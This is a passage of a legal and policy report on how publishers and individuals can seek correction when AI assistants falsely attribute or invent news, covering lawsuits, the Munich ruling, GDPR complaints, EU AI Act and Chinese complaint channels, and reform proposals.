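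On 4 September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide central questions without a trial. The arguments are mostly about copying. OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken, according to PPC Land. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the court dismissed some claims in August, so the case may be narrower than it was in 2025. The parties could also settle the copyright dispute without a court deciding whether falsely crediting a newspaper damages its trademark.

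Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, and the owner of the *New York Post* sued Perplexity in October 2024. They claim dilution and false designation of origin over "made-up text" that Perplexity attributed to their publications (Loeb & Loeb, 2025). According to their complaint, Perplexity reproduced two paragraphs of a *Post* article about the congressman Jim Jordan and then added five that were not in it, so a reader could not have told where the real article stopped.

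The court refused to dismiss the Perplexity case in August 2025, but that dispute was over whether a New York court could hear it (Bloomberg Law, *Case*, 2025). The two sides were still gathering evidence in April 2026, when the judge ordered Perplexity to hand over seven more months of user logs (Moreno, *Dow Jones Wins Order For More Months Of Perplexity AI Logs*, 2026).

The most direct ruling on false designation came in *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*. Fourteen news organisations sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company, partly over invented articles that its model had attributed to them. When asked for a *Guardian* article about the 2023 massacre at Israel's Nova music festival, for example, the model produced text that confused the massacre with a 2020 shooting in Nova Scotia. The judge refused to dismiss the trade mark claims, which the law firm Thompson Coburn considers the most novel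 part of the case.

Even if all these publishers won, trade mark law would cover only some of the errors that assistants make. It suits cases where an assistant invents an article and attributes it to a famous publisher. It would be harder to apply where the assistant links correctly to a real article but summarises it badly. If the assistant left out the publisher's name, there would be no false use of its mark to complain about.

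### The UK right against false attribution

Section 84 of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 seems to fit this problem well. It gives a person the right not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them as its author. The politician Alan Clark used it in 1998 against the publisher of the *Evening Standard*, which had run spoof diaries under his name and photograph. The column also named its real author, but the court found that many readers would still be misled. By the same reasoning, a small label saying that AI may make mistakes might not protect a developer.

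It is doubtful whether a company can use the right. The Act gives it to "a person", which in UK statutes normally includes companies. But the right lasts until 20 years after the person's death, and the author of a literary work is whoever created it, which suggests Parliament had human beings in mind. A journalist whose name an assistant put on an invented article would have a much better claim than the newspaper.

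Another obstacle is that "According to the BBC" credits the BBC with a report, which is not obviously the same as naming it as the author of a literary work. In addition, someone who communicates a work to the public online infringes the right only if they know, or have reason to believe, that the attribution is false. A developer could say that it had no idea until someone complained, but that defence would be hard to maintain after a complaint with proof.

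A UK publisher would be safer suing for passing off, a claim that Clark also won. The claim protects the goodwill attached to a name, and companies can bring it. The publisher has to prove that the false credit misled people and caused damage, or was likely to do so.

### Defamation in the United States

Defamation concerns harm to reputation, so the claim usually belongs to whoever the statement is about, not to the publisher cited for it. A newspaper could sue if the false citation damaged its own reputation. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun rights group. The lawsuit was real, but it did not involve Walters or embezzlement. Riehl soon found that the summary was wrong and published nothing. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia court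 ruled against him in May 2025.

The judge gave several reasons, each enough to defeat the claim:

- **Meaning and warnings.** OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong, and ChatGPT had told Riehl during the conversation that it could not open the document. A reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the summary as fact, and he did not believe it.
- **Fault.** Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless. The judge rejected the argument that releasing a system known to make mistakes was negligent in itself, since that would make a developer liable however much care it took. As a public figure, Walters also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and he could not.
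- **Damage.** Walters accepted that he had suffered no actual loss. He could not claim punitive damages either, because Georgia law requires a claimant to ask for a correction or retraction first, and he had not.

The ruling may protect developers less than it appears to. Riehl was unusually sceptical, had access to the real lawsuit, and was the only person known to have read the false summary. The case would have been harder for OpenAI to defend if Walters had complained, ChatGPT had repeated the accusation, and an employer had then dismissed him. A complaint notifies the developer of the error, so ignoring the complaint is stronger evidence of fault than the first mistake.

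Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says it has the evidence of damage that Walters lacked. Google's AI Overview stated that the company was "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" over deceptive sales practices, according to the law firm Haynes Boone (2026). No government had ever sued it. According to Wolf River's complaint, none of the sources cited in the overview supported the claim. Customers told the company that they had cancelled contracts after finding the accusation through Google, PPC Land reports. Before suing, Wolf River tried unsuccessfully to correct the error with Google's own tools (Deccan Herald).

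The citations could hurt Google's defence because they make the answer look checked, which may weaken a general warning, and because they gave Google sources to compare the answer with. Wolf River is a private business, so unless the court treated it as a public figure, it would probably have to prove only that Google was careless about the truth.

So far the Wolf River litigation has mostly been about which court should hear it. Google tried to move the case from state to federal court, but in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that it had asked too late. A letter enclosed with Wolf River's March 2025 complaint put the company's 2024 losses at $24.7 million, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. No court has yet decided whether the AI Overview was defamatory or caused those losses.

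In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the conservative activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google. Starbuck says Google's former chatbot, Bard, produced falsehoods about him, including accusations of sexual assault. The judge called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but applied ordinary principles at this stage, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a Hoover Institution discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, notes that Delaware's rules make it unusually easy to get past this stage. It also argues that Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for other people's posts, does not protect text written by AI.

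Two suits filed in 2026 are closer to the errors that concern publishers. The plaintiffs say that AI summaries overstated the accusations in published documents. In one case, the US financial regulator had accused a businessman of fraud and of failing to register securities, but before trial the court had ruled against him only on registration. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) notes that such claims are common against newspapers. Judges therefore already have ways to decide whether a summary changed a document's meaning, which a complaints office would also have to decide.

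### The Munich ruling

The most important European ruling so far is the Munich judgment of 28 May 2026 on two AI Overviews that linked two publishing companies to fraud. Munich Regional Court I (2026), or LG München I, ordered Google not to repeat most of the false statements. Each breach could cost Google up to €250,000. The order is an interim injunction, which gives temporary protection before any full trial, and Google said it would appeal (Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated false claims* (2026)).

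The decision depended on whether the overviews were Google's own statements. German courts had protected search engines from most liability for the pages they find, because people need search engines to use the internet and the companies cannot investigate every page. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to AI Overviews, because people can search without them and Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it. Above all, the overviews contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages.

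The judges also worried that the publishers would have no remedy. The publishers could not sue the law firm whose page Google cited, because it had never written about them. If Google were liable only for obvious errors, nobody would be answerable for the accusation. The court was willing to consider requiring Google to check an overview only after a complaint. That rule would not have protected Google, because the publishers had complained twice and, in the court's view, Google should have checked even for errors that were not obvious.

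Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that being able to disprove a statement with further research does not make it harmless. German law already protects people from false headlines that passers-by read without opening the newspaper, and an AI Overview can likewise be understood on its own. The overviews also gave no sign that they might be wrong. Walters lost partly because of OpenAI's warnings, but the two rulings don't flatly contradict each other, because the Georgia case concerned one sceptical journalist in a conversation full of warning signs and the Munich judges had to consider ordinary users of a search engine.

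The publishers did not have to prove that Google was careless or that they had lost money, because they sought a court order, not damages. Google had to prove that the most damaging factual claims were true, such as the claim that the publishers demanded payment from customers who had already paid, and it could not. It pointed to critical customer reviews, but the court found that unverified reviews were not proof.

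The judges did not consider a milder claim, that the publishers worked with a particular debt collection agency, damaging enough to make Google prove it. The publishers therefore had to show that it was false, but they offered no evidence and lost on that point. This matters for misattribution because many false credits are embarrassing but not defamatory. A publisher can often prove such an error from its own archive, but it would also have to show that the error harmed its standing as a business.

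The court rejected Google's argument that it no longer needed to act because the overviews had changed. Google had not promised to pay a penalty if the statements returned, and could not rule out that they would. The judges saw the variability of AI answers as a reason for a lasting order, though the CMA had treated it as a reason against a complaints process. The order also applies outside Germany.

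The Munich ruling came from a regional court, and other German courts may disagree. But a Hamburg court had already issued an interim order against xAI in September 2025, after Grok falsely stated that Campact, a German campaign group, received taxpayers' money.

### The right to have personal data corrected

People in the EU can also use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to keep personal data accurate. Article 16 gives individuals the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay. A company normally has a month to respond, and a dissatisfied person can complain to a national data protection authority for free. They don't have to prove that the error damaged their reputation.

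In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. The public figure had asked OpenAI to correct or delete the date. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. OpenAI could block information from appearing in response to the person's name, but it could not block the date without hiding other details too. Noyb asked the authority to investigate, order OpenAI to comply and impose a fine.

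The next case noyb brought involved a more serious error than a wrong birthday. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model to stop producing such results, and to fine the company.

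OpenAI said publicly that the answer came from a version of ChatGPT it had since improved with web search. By then ChatGPT's answers no longer described Holmen as a murderer, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model. It is legally difficult to decide whether a model "holds" a false statement that it can generate. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that language models do not store personal data, though it accepted that people have rights over the finished product's output about them. If that is right, blocking the output could be enough, and Holmen would not be entitled to a change in the model.

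The authorities have been slow to rule, and neither complaint had led to an announced decision by late 2025. The Austrian authority passed the first complaint to Ireland, where OpenAI has its EU base. The Irish authority received it in September 2024 and said six months later that it was still handling the case. In Holmen's case, noyb directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company, hoping that the Norwegian authority would decide it.

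Regulators have, however, taken positions on the general question. Italy's authority temporarily banned ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and set conditions in April for lifting the ban. One condition was that people, including those who did not use ChatGPT, could have false details about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. In 2024 a joint taskforce of the EU's authorities concluded that warnings about possible errors are useful but do not satisfy the duty of accuracy. Such warnings are therefore a weaker defence under EU data protection law than they were for OpenAI in Georgia.

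Article 19 of the GDPR could go further than any of the procedures described so far. When a company corrects someone's data, it must tell every recipient of the data about the correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. An assistant's users could plausibly count as recipients. If so, Holmen could ask OpenAI to notify anyone else who had read the false claim that he was a murderer. OpenAI would probably object that finding them would take disproportionate effort, and no authority seems to have required such notice.

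The GDPR protects only individuals, so the Munich court refused to apply it, and the BBC and Merseyside Police could not use it either, but a journalist can. In 2024 Microsoft's Copilot said that Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, had committed crimes he had covered. According to German press reports, the false answers disappeared for a few days after he turned to the Bavarian data protection authority, then came back.

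### What claimants have obtained

| Case | Time from start to latest known step | What a court has ordered about the false statements |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | 23 months, to judgment | Nothing, since the claim failed |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | 10 months, to a ruling on which court should hear it | Nothing yet |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | 9 months, to permission to proceed | Nothing yet |
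| *The New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI* | 32 months, to requests for judgment without trial | Nothing yet |
| *Dow Jones v. Perplexity* | 17 months, to an order for more evidence | Nothing yet |
| Munich publishers v. Google | Under 4 months from their lawyers' first letter | An interim ban on repeating most of them |

US litigation is too slow for news. By the time *The New York Times* gets a judgment, OpenAI will have replaced the models in the newspaper's complaint several times. Litigation is also expensive. The newspaper's parent company reported spending $10.8 million on its generative AI litigation in 2024 alone, and in the US even a successful claimant usually pays its own lawyers. A local newspaper could not afford such a case over one invented article.

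Germany is much more promising for a small company. The Munich publishers got an order in the time Apple and Google can take to release one or two software updates, and the court made Google pay 80% of the costs. But the publishers risked having to pay Google's costs if they lost. Their claim also depended on serious harm to their business reputation, so a publisher that had only lost credit for a scoop would have struggled to bring it.

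In the UK, a company suing for defamation must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. Public bodies such as local councils cannot sue for defamation, a rule that probably also applies to Merseyside Police. Individual officers could sue if the answer identified them.

A publisher that wins in court doesn't necessarily get a correction. Successful defamation cases in the US mainly lead to damages, because courts there are reluctant to forbid speech. In a trademark dilution case, but not usually in a defamation case, a court would normally order the developer to stop, and it would award money only if the developer had acted wilfully. The Munich order comes closest to a correction, but it does not require Google to tell people that the overviews they read were false.

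Some claimants have obtained results without a ruling. Meta settled an earlier suit by Starbuck within four months and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. An AI Overview that linked the Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac to criminal offences no longer appears, according to Search Engine Journal, although he is still suing Google. Public pressure may have mattered more than the law in both cases, as it did in the BBC's dispute with Apple.

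Courts can also make developers hand over evidence that no complainant could otherwise obtain. Perplexity's user logs, for example, might show how often it attributed invented text to *The Wall Street Journal*. But Law360's *Dow Jones & Company, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc* reports that in March 2026 the judge refused to make Perplexity produce documents on how it measures its own performance. OpenAI fought an order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, arguing that it invaded users' privacy. Much of the best evidence in that case is blacked out in the public filings, so other publishers can't use it to support their own complaints.

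## AI-specific complaint rules and proposals

Trade mark, defamation and data protection law predate AI assistants, but some newer rules deal with AI directly and let people complain about it. The EU's rules cover copyright and breaches of its AI Act, but not false attribution as such. Since 2023, China has required AI developers to handle complaints from the public. Broadcasters, think tanks and legislators have proposed other measures, but most are for better attribution, labels or data and would not entitle a publisher to a decision about a particular error.

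### Copyright complaints under the EU code

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to have a policy for complying with copyright law. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they meet this duty and others. Companies that sign up to the code's copyright chapter commit to accepting complaints.

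Under Measure 1.5 of the chapter, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, each signatory names a contact point for copyright owners and lets them complain electronically, either directly or through a representative such as a collecting society. A complaint must be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". The signatory must act on it diligently, without arbitrariness and within a reasonable time. It can ignore complaints that are manifestly unfounded or that repeat one from the same owner that it has already answered.

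This resembles the Digital Services Act's standard for notices of illegal content. But the measure sets no deadline in days, doesn't require the company to give reasons, and provides no outside appeal.

News publishers usually own the copyright in their articles, so most could use the channel. However, the complaint has to be that the company broke one of the chapter's own commitments, which are mainly to:

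- draw up and follow a copyright policy
- respect paywalls, and keep crawlers away from sites that courts or authorities recognise as persistent infringers
- obey machine-readable instructions from publishers that restrict crawling
- take proportionate steps to stop models from reproducing training content unlawfully
- prohibit users from infringing copyright with the model.

None of these concerns accuracy or credit, so CBC could not have used the channel to complain about the claims Gemini wrongly attributed to it. CBC would have had a stronger case if Gemini had reproduced a real CBC article word for word. Even then, the commitment on outputs covers only training content, so it may not apply to an article the assistant retrieved to answer a question.

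The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and must show in another way that it complies with the copyright rules. Apple, Meta and Perplexity are not on the list. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation. Some copyright owners thought the code demanded too little. The Swedish rights organisation Rättighetsalliansen complained in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* that the draft restricted their ability to submit complaints.

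The code's signatories now need a contact point and a way of handling complaints, which they could also use for false attributions. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, will review the code at least every two years, so there will be chances to propose a commitment on attribution. But companies sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and this commitment would go beyond the Act, which doesn't require a model's developer to attribute news correctly. Signatories can also withdraw at any time.

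### What people can report under the AI Act

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, a regulator that enforces it. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Decoded* that complainants do not need a specific interest in the matter. The BBC, Merseyside Police and an ordinary reader could all complain, whereas the GDPR gives rights only to individuals.

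The AI Office handles complaints about assistants whose developer also built the underlying model, and about AI inside the largest search engines and platforms. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* lists Google Search and Bing among these search engines and platforms. The AI Office should therefore handle complaints about ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews. National authorities deal with most other systems.

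To complain under the AI Act, a person fills in a form with their name, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description of the alleged breach. According to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, the complainant receives a reference number, and the AI Office tells them if the complaint is outside its remit. It may also pass the complaint to another authority if the complainant agrees. Complaints help the regulator decide what to investigate, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a ruling. Under the Act's article on complaints, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they are "taken into account for the purpose of conducting market surveillance activities". The Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* describes individual complaints as "an essential contribution" to enforcement.

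A misrepresented publisher would also struggle to identify a breach. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required developers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system and to mark generated content. An assistant that does both but credits Tagesschau with something it never said has not broken Article 50. The Act requires accuracy only from high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 86, which entitles people to an explanation of some decisions about them, also applies only to decisions based on high-risk systems, as Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* sets out.

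Legislators added no remedy of their own to the Act because, according to the European Commission's *Recital 170*, EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights AI systems affect. This reasoning is reasonable in Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case, since he could use data protection law against the false murder story, although the authorities have been slow. It is much less convincing for a broadcaster that lost credit for a report or had a quotation altered, because such errors often break no law.

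The AI Office's form also excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out model developers' duties, including the copyright policy. A separate channel covers those articles, but the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) reserves it for companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. If OpenAI ignored a newspaper's copyright complaint under the code, the newspaper could not use this channel as a copyright owner. It might qualify if it ran its own chatbot on OpenAI's model, but it would then be complaining about a supplier it depended on, and the complaint would still not be about a false credit.

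### China's duty to answer the public

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) contain the closest existing equivalent to a general complaints duty. They took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. In the unofficial translation, Article 15 requires providers to set up an easy way to complain, publish their procedure and response times, handle complaints promptly and report the outcome. The table compares this duty with the EU channels.

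| Channel | Who may complain | Subject of the complaint | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Measure 1.5 | Copyright owners and their representatives | Breaches of the code's copyright chapter | Act diligently within a reasonable time |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Any person or organisation | Breaches of the AI Act; the AI Office's form excludes the duties of model developers | Take the complaint into account when supervising companies |
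| AI Act, Article 89(2) | Companies that build on another company's model | Breaches of model developers' duties | Examine the complaint |
| China's measures, Article 15 | The public | Not specified | Handle it promptly and report the outcome |

The Chinese duty is broader than the EU ones because Article 15 doesn't limit complaints to users, copyright owners or illegal content. The provider must tell the complainant what it decided, which Apple and OpenAI do not promise people who use their feedback forms. A misrepresented publisher can also rely on other articles, under which providers must take effective measures to make generated content more accurate and reliable, must not infringe other people's reputations, and bear responsibility as producers of the content. When providers find illegal content, they must stop generating it and correct the problem, for example by training the model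 further.

The measures set no deadline for providers to respond, but require them to publish their own time limits. Users can also complain to the authorities, which can order corrections or suspend a service, but no body independent of the government reviews the provider's decision.

This lack of independence matters because the same measures ban content that harms the nation's image and require providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values". An official could use the complaints portal to have the provider remove an accurate answer about a scandal. A publisher that requested an accurate summary of its report on that scandal would be asking for something the law may forbid. Other countries could copy Article 15 without the content rules, but they would need someone independent to decide whether an answer was wrong.

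### What broadcasters and publishers have asked for

On 5 May 2025, the EBU and the World Association of News Publishers (WAN-IFRA) launched *News Integrity in the Age of AI*, a set of five principles for a joint code of practice with technology companies. Broadcasting associations from North America, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region endorsed it, as did FIPP, an association of magazine and other media companies. The EBU's *Media outlets worldwide join call for AI companies to help protect news* (2025) sets out the principles:

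1. AI developers use news only with the originator's authorisation.
2. They fairly recognise its value.
3. They make the original source of AI-generated material "apparent and accessible".
4. They draw on a range of news media.
5. They enter a formal dialogue with news organisations to develop standards of safety, accuracy and transparency.

After the EBU and BBC study of AI assistants appeared in October 2025, the EBU, WAN-IFRA and FIPP promoted the principles through the "Facts In: Facts Out" campaign. The fifth principle had invited companies to talk, but the wording became firmer in FIPP's *Join the call for truth in AI with FACTS IN : FACTS OUT*, where they "must engage openly" with the media. The campaign asks news organisations to endorse the principles, share the study and seek contact with regulators. WAN-IFRA's chief executive, Vincent Peyregne, described it as "not about blame".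 The campaign was still urging AI companies to be open about their sources in January 2026, according to Catholic Connect's *International Media Demand AI Giants to Stop Twisting the News* (2026).

None of the five principles gives a publisher or reader a right to complain about an individual answer. The third is also weaker than its heading, "Accuracy and attribution matter", because the sentence that follows is only a request for a visible source. ChatGPT's false answer about Merseyside Police would have met that request because it linked to the right BBC article. A complaints process could come out of the dialogue on standards, but the first two principles suggest that consent and payment are higher priorities.

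The EBU has also called for "ongoing independent monitoring" of assistants, and the EBU and its members are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, digital services and media pluralism. Barbara Massing, director general of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, went further when the study came out, saying it was high time for political regulation and calling for creators to receive a fair share of the revenue.

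Regular monitoring would show whether assistants were improving and give regulators the evidence of a pattern that the DSA's rules on systemic risk require. An outside monitor would put the same questions to every assistant, so it would also produce the comparable accuracy figures that the CMA lacked. Developers might try to game the test, but the monitor could keep its questions secret and change them.

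Although monitoring would not oblige a developer to correct anything, the monitor could send each error it found to the developer and publish how long the correction took. This would take little extra work once someone had checked the answer. Publishers would learn more from it about how developers respond to complaints than from a yearly error rate. Unlike the assessors in the 2025 study, the monitor would need to be independent of the broadcasters as well as the developers.

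### Labels for AI news

The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, published its proposals on 30 January 2026. Powell and Jung (2026), in *AI's got news for you*, argue that AI is becoming a main way people reach the news. The report found that assistants rely heavily on a few outlets. On average, 34% of each tool's journalistic citations went to one news brand, according to Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*.

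IPPR's *Revealed* lists three recommendations for the UK government: make AI companies pay for the news they use, introduce standard "nutrition labels" for AI news, and fund an AI news service led by the BBC. According to Briefly's *AI-generated news should carry 'nutrition' labels, thinktank says*, the labels, which remain a recommendation, would show what information an answer drew on, such as peer-reviewed studies or articles from professional news organisations.

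A label would help readers judge an answer's sources, but not whether the answer reported them correctly. Its value to a misrepresented publisher would depend on how the developer produced it. If the language model wrote the label, it could repeat a false credit from its answer, as Gemini might have done by listing CBC among its sources for the Los Angeles fires. If the developer generated the label from a record of the pages retrieved, the label would not have listed CBC, and a reader could have noticed that it didn't match the answer. A rule on labels should therefore require developers to generate them from retrieval records.

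The IPPR proposed a BBC-led AI service to protect independent news, but the service could do more for correction than the labels the think tank also proposed. The BBC already handles editorial complaints about its own journalism. If it published AI answers under its own name, people could reasonably expect the same complaints procedure to cover those answers. The procedure would not help anyone whom ChatGPT or Gemini had misrepresented.

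AI companies have not published detailed objections to the labels, but they are likely to resist mandatory wording and design. A label can also make the sourcing look more certain than it is, because it may list pages that the search found but the model barely used.

### A record of how assistants use sources

OpenAttribution, a group that develops open-source tools for measuring what content contributes to AI answers, proposed a technical way to keep such records. In February 2026, its *CMA Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) asked the UK regulator to make Google give publishers raw data on when Google's AI retrieves a page, cites it or displays it to a user, and when the user engages with it. Publishers would receive the data through Search Console and a standard software interface, so that outsiders could check Google's figures. OpenAttribution compares this with online advertising,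 where it says platforms' own figures gained trust only after others could verify them.

OpenAttribution also wants a "contribution score" that estimates how much a source influenced an answer. A citation count doesn't show whether a source was major or minor, or whether the answer cited it to support a claim or to contradict one. OpenAttribution has built a prototype but has not run it at full scale. The group considers attribution straightforward when an assistant retrieves a page to answer a question, but not yet feasible at scale for what a model learned in training.

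Event records would help with some complaints more than others. In the Merseyside case, they could have shown that ChatGPT retrieved the BBC article and displayed a link to it, but the BBC would still have needed the text of the answer to show that it had the events in the wrong order. When Gemini falsely credited CBC, the records could have shown that it retrieved nothing from CBC. That would have been strong evidence of misattribution, but not proof, since the model might have learned something from CBC during training.

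The closest thing to a complaint process that OpenAttribution proposed is a menu where publishers withdrawing content from AI search would select a reason, with "misrepresentation" as one option. It wanted the answers combined to reveal patterns, so individual publishers would not have received a reply. The CMA's final rule includes neither the menu nor the full event record.

Google's main cost objection was to a different request from the group, that Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. Google estimated that this would cost it at least £150 million a year, but OpenAttribution notes that the CMA had limited confidence in the cost estimates. Sharing event data seems much cheaper. Since February 2026, Microsoft has shown publishers how often Copilot and Bing's AI summaries cite them, though without data on clicks. Privacy is a stronger objection, because detailed records for a rarely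 read page might reveal what one person had asked. Leaving out the questions and grouping small numbers would reduce that risk, but would also make individual errors harder to trace.

### Bills and government plans in 2026

Governments and legislators have mostly focused on other problems. On 8 December 2026, the UK government opened a seven-week consultation on extending the Online Safety Act to standalone AI chatbots, according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026). The change would let Ofcom enforce rules on illegal content in one-to-one conversations with an assistant. Like the EU's notice procedure, those rules would not cover most false attributions, because they are lawful.

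British news companies want a separate AI transparency bill. *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that they backed a law against deceptive scraping in June, after a similar attempt in New York state. By October, news executives and editors were asking the prime minister to support a bill, according to *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*. Such a law could help a publisher trace an error by showing which company had taken an article, but the publisher would still have no right to have the error corrected.

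Germany's federal states are preparing a new media treaty. *Broadcasting Commission publishes key points for new state digital media treaty* (Meese, 2025) reports that they adopted its key points in October 2025, with aims including financial support for journalism and protecting diversity of opinion. According to the government of North Rhine-Westphalia (Landesregierung NRW), the states want the treaty's second part to cover AI services. *Handlungsempfehlungen GVK Gutachten 2026* (2026), published by the German media authorities, recommends measures including clearer labels for chatbots and privileged treatment for trustworthy sources, such as public broadcasters. If assistants gave those sources more prominence without becoming more accurate, they might also misrepresent them more often.

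A South Korean law that took effect in July 2026 lets courts award damages of up to five times the proven loss against news organisations and social media influencers who spread falsehoods for profit or to cause harm, according to JURIST's *South Korea enforces amended law on false and manipulated information* (2026). A news organisation that published an assistant's false claim could therefore face greater legal risk than before, but the company whose assistant produced the claim is not among the law's main targets.

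A New York bill comes closest to rewarding companies for correcting errors with individual users. Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) in February 2025. It would stop companies from disclaiming liability when a chatbot gives a user materially misleading or incorrect information that causes financial loss or other demonstrable harm. A company would avoid liability if it corrected the information and "substantially or completely cured the harm" within 30 days of notice. This would give it a reason to correct the error with the person who received the false answer, which Apple did not do after the false BBC alerts.

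The bill seems aimed at customer service, since it also requires a chatbot's answers to match the company's own policies and product details. Its broad wording might cover an assistant that answers news questions, but a reader would have to prove that the answer had harmed them. This part of the bill covers only harm to users, so it would not help publishers or the subjects of false statements. It also would not create a complaints body, so a user whose complaint the company rejected would have to go to court.

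A developer could object that it cannot reliably correct an answer that varies from one user to the next, or undo a decision someone has already made because of it. The 30-day rule doesn't fully resolve this problem, because a company that repaired its system in time would still be liable if it could not also cure the harm. The bill was in committee in January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S05668* (2025). A companion bill, the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A222A* (2025), contains the same 30-day rule and is before the Assembly's consumer affairs committee.

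## One false attribution taken through every procedure

This example is invented. A local newspaper in England reports that police have charged a building contractor with fraud and that a councillor will be a witness at his trial. Ten days before the councillor stands for re-election, Google's AI Overview for her name attributes to the newspaper the claim that police have charged her with fraud, and links to the article. One voter believes the overview and votes for her opponent. A shop owner who supports her thinks the newspaper has smeared her and cancels £600 of advertising.

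The councillor is the subject of the false statement, the newspaper is the misrepresented publisher, and the voter is the misled reader. Two of the procedures below apply only in the EU, so for those, the same events take place in an Irish town.

### What each procedure offers

All three can press the thumbs-down button and choose "Not factually correct", provided the overview appears on their own screens. They don't have to provide proof, and Google doesn't have to reply. Google also has an online form for legal complaints, but the Munich publishers waited about three weeks before Google asked them for more information. At that pace, the election would be over before Google asked the councillor for any. Under its UK rule, the CMA expects Google to publish an account of how it "deals with factual inaccuracies when they arise". She could learn from that account how Google usually handles such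 reports, but not what happened to hers.

A press regulator would serve all three better if it had authority over Google. If Google had joined IPSO, anyone could complain about the inaccuracy, although IPSO would consider the councillor's position before taking up a complaint from the newspaper or the voter. The complainant would only have to show that the article called the councillor a witness and the overview did not. If Google refused to settle, the 12-member Complaints Committee described in IPSO's *Making a complaint* would rule, and could require a correction and decide where Google had to show it. According to IPSO's *Complaints FAQs*, cases that go to the committee take three to six months.

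In Ireland, all three could try sending Google a notice under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). They would have to explain why the overview was illegal, most likely because it defamed the councillor. Google might reply that the overview is its own text, not something it hosts for a user. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) offer a partial answer in *Between search and platform*. They argue that search engines are hosting services because they store users' queries to personalise results, and because legislators rejected a proposal to make search engines a separate category.

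If they are right, the councillor could argue from the Act's wording. Article 16, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, covers "specific items of information" on a hosting company's service, without stating that a user must have supplied them. But it would be odd if storing one person's query brought Google's own answer under rules meant for other people's content. Even a valid notice would lead only to a decision by Google, because the Act's outside dispute bodies hear only cases about online platforms.

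The UK rule for Google gives nobody a right to a CMA ruling on a single answer. The CMA invites comments by email or through trade associations, and the newspaper's complaint might help it spot a pattern. The newspaper could also sue, because section 101 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act, in *Part 1 Digital Markets* (2024), treats the rule as a duty Google owes to anyone a breach may affect. A person who suffers loss or damage from a breach can ask the High Court or the Competition Appeal Tribunal for damages or an injunction. Claimants need not wait for the CMA to investigate, according to the law firm Linklaters' *The Digital Markets Competition and Consumers Act*.

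This right would be hard to use. The newspaper would have to prove that Google failed to take reasonable steps to attribute content accurately and that this failure cost it the £600, and Google would hold most of the evidence. The councillor's claim would be weaker still, because section 101 keeps the usual limits on suing for breach of a statutory duty, including the requirement that the harm be of the kind the rule was meant to prevent. The CMA wrote this rule mainly to help publishers decide how to deal with Google. The voter has lost nothing that a court could measure.

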